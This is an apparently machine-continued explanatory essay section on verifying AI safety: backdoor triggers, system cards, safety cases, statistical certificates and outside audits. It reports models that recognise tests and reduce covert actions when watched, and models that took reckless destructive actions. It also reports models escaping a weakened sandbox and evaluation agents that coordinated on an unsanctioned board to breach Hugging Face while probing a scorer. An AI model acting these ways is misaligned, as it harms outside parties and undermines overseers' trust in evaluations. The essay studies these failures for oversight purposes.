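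A clean search is more reassuring if the clue is more likely to point to the right place. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 10% chance that its network contains a trigger. If the 50 words would include an existing trigger 90% of the time, a clean search lowers that chance to about 1.1%. If they would include it only 25% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. The engineers could estimate this detection rate by planting triggers in copies of the network and checking how often the method finds them, much as Sheshadri and colleagues did with hidden behaviours. But triggers planted for practice may be easier to find than one that somebody wanted to hide.

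## Evidence from deployed systems and their audits

Developers release models long before anyone can explain most of what happens inside them. They justify each release in a system card, which describes how they tested the model and which risks they think remain. The main claims in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rest mostly on black-box understanding.

### The claims in one system card

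| Claim about Opus 5.5 | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It could help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones | Tests of the model, which showed weaknesses Anthropic had seen in an earlier one | Users may find ways around the weaknesses |
| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and AI has not been shown to double the pace of development | Tests of the model and measurements of the company's progress | The true figure may be above two |
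| Nothing indicates that it can develop novel cyberattack capabilities | Cybersecurity tests | The tests may not draw out everything it can do |
| Nobody has found a critical way around its cyber safeguards | Attempts to break them | Someone may try a better attack |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | A longer argument in a separate risk report | The model may behave differently outside tests |

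Testers can check the first four claims without understanding the model's internals. The third and fourth claims are only that people looked for something and didn't find it, so their value depends on how thorough the search was.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. But a good overall result can hide a specific weakness. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

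Anthropic also uses a model's written reasoning and its internals. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, it relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

In an earlier card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behaviour alone could hardly establish that awareness, because a model that didn't realise it was breaking a rule might act the same way. The finding helps diagnose a fault, but it doesn't certify that the model is safe.

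*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic stated some conclusions about another model more confidently than its methods justified. Monitors miss reasoning that never appears in the text, and most of the evaluator models came from the same family as the model they evaluated. If they share its assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed preparing safety cases before frontier training runs, the runs that produce the most capable models. Preparing them that early makes sense if a model can do harm during training or testing.

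At that stage, though, there is no finished model to test or look inside, so the evidence has to come from smaller or earlier models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and the controls around the training run. The controls are the easiest part to verify. For example, engineers might prove that a program forwards messages only to addresses on an approved list, whatever the model tries to send. The forecasts are much weaker evidence, especially if capabilities improve faster than expected.

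Anthropic already organises its argument about misalignment risk as numbered claims, and with each new model it reports only what has changed. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes the November update. Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly, and its greater abilities weakened the support for two other claims. Anthropic still considered its conclusions secure because they had more support than they needed.

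Zvi broadly accepts this for now, but worries that the format will let people keep relying on an argument after it has stopped being credible, because each change looks too small to matter. Suppose people start 99% confident in the conclusion and each release should lower their confidence by one percentage point. No single release would seem to require a new argument, but after ten the chance of being wrong would have risen from 1% to 11%.

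### A statistical certificate for regulators

Laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe, but don't specify an acceptable failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate to fill this gap. A regulator sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of changes to an input, ε, that the system must tolerate. The developer then tests whether the system meets that standard, without needing access to its internals.

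Their example is a car's automatic brake, which relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians:

1. Select images at random from those in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. Alter each image many times within ε, by adding glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise.
3. For every altered image, record the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, use the curve to calculate how often one would be high enough to cause a mistake. If they don't, try rescaling them first.
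4. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is at most δ.

The third step lets a small sample support a claim about very rare failures. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a mistake requires a score of 0.5, which is six standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in a billion would be that high.

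But the calculation depends on the curve being accurate where there are no data. Suppose one alteration in 10,000 makes the network fail completely. A sample of 1,000 alterations would have about a 90% chance of missing every such case, and the sampled scores could look normal. The true failure rate would then be about 100,000 times the calculated one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

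They report that the method came within 1% of exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, in under 16 minutes rather than hours. This is good support for using it to estimate ordinary failure rates. But their example sets δ at 10⁻⁹, the aviation standard for catastrophic failures per hour, and an error of 0.01 percentage points would be 100,000 times larger than that.

The margin in step 4 is a problem too. To make it no larger than t with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

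n = ln(100) / (2t²)

images. With t = 10⁻⁹, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, the test would take some 73,000 years. Levy and Perl note that the inequality is very conservative, and their braking example is a proof of concept without results from a real car. The units also need care, since a camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, and a failure rate per picture is not a failure rate per hour.

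Even a valid certificate wouldn't cover deliberate attacks, fairness or conditions outside ε. A network could also pass while missing many pedestrians in clear images, because step 1 starts with pedestrians it has already detected. For language models, random typing errors often produce scores that don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee doesn't hold, although the estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the truth in one comparison.

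The regulator still has to decide how many failures people should accept and which changes are realistic. Levy and Perl want it to do so publicly before testing begins, which seems right, because measuring the network can't settle either question.

Courts also lack numbers. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that New York's rules and guidance on legal AI call for error rates nobody has measured, and rely instead on training, checklists and human review. Review works reasonably well for invented citations, which a lawyer can look up, but badly for important cases the AI left out, because nothing in the draft points to them and the lawyer has to redo the research to find them.

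### Models that recognise tests

In 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI investigated whether models act differently when they recognise a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

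Later models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. It also reported that Mythos 5 didn't always put such awareness into words, so counting mentions underestimates it. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

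The same report gives results from more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

To see whether test recognition could explain the latest drop, suppose a model never escapes when it recognises a test and otherwise escapes with probability u. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate is

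(1 − r)u

If u was the same for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, the newer model must have recognised at least 85% of the tests for the rate to fall from 21% to 3.1%. That seems high, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. But if it recognised half of the tests, its escape rate in the others would be 6.2%, twice the published figure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers.

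METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

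Investigators can count messages in a log without trusting what the agents wrote about themselves. Motives are harder to establish because written reasoning may be unfaithful. Still, the written reasoning gave investigators an explanation they could not have gotten from outcomes alone. This kind of evidence will be harder to get from models like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is less monitorable.

The incident also undermines the common statistical assumption that runs are independent. By the rule of three, 1,200 independent runs without a failure would suggest a failure rate below 0.25%. Agents that exchange messages are not independent, because one bad idea can spread to hundreds of them. The absence of failures among 1,200 such agents might be little stronger evidence than the absence of a failure in a single run.

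Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What auditors need to see

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is much more efficient than guessing. They can also retrain a copy to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, and check a proposed explanation of the model's behaviour against its internals.

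The auditing experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues are consistent with this, even though their best tools were black-box, because an auditor with the weights can still use every black-box tool. Some of those tools also need access that an ordinary chat window doesn't provide, such as the ability to make a model continue plain text.

Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how developers trained and tested the model. This would help with the problem in the separation theorem, where a trigger never appears in the test data, because training records might show where the trigger came from.

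Developers worry that wider access would expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises. These safeguards could protect the weights reasonably well, but they don't determine how much auditors may disclose to others.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates both the value of outside-the-box access and the problem of publishing what such access reveals. Over 11 weeks, METR studied data on computing, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

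METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Lorica adds that including other companies' models in the comparison lowers the estimate to 1.4.

These figures are relevant to the second claim in the Opus 5.5 card, that Anthropic's measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its contribution raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which supports Anthropic's wording. But the same calculation gives about 2.4 at the upper end of the interval, so the figures don't rule out a doubling.

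METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic said in November that Mythos 5.2 had not doubled the company's pace of AI research. Zvi objected that Anthropic's own estimate was a factor of 1.88, and that 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the doubling threshold after all, because its policy also counts acceleration it expects from future models. Anthropic had changed its basis for applying the threshold, which didn't require a new measurement of Mythos 5.2.

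Such judgements may become harder. In late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

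That is a serious reason, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its findings, which helps readers judge how much is missing. Even so, most readers cannot fully check how METR reached its findings. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

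In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The commitment was part of Amodei's call to slow AI development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported that call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

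McCandlish describes METR's assessment as separate from this commitment. Evaluators with a permanent place inside a company could follow a training run as it happens and ask for new tests when something looks wrong, instead of reconstructing events afterwards. They would be in a much better position to judge a model's safety, but if developers can still redact the evidence, everyone else will still have to trust the evaluators' judgment.
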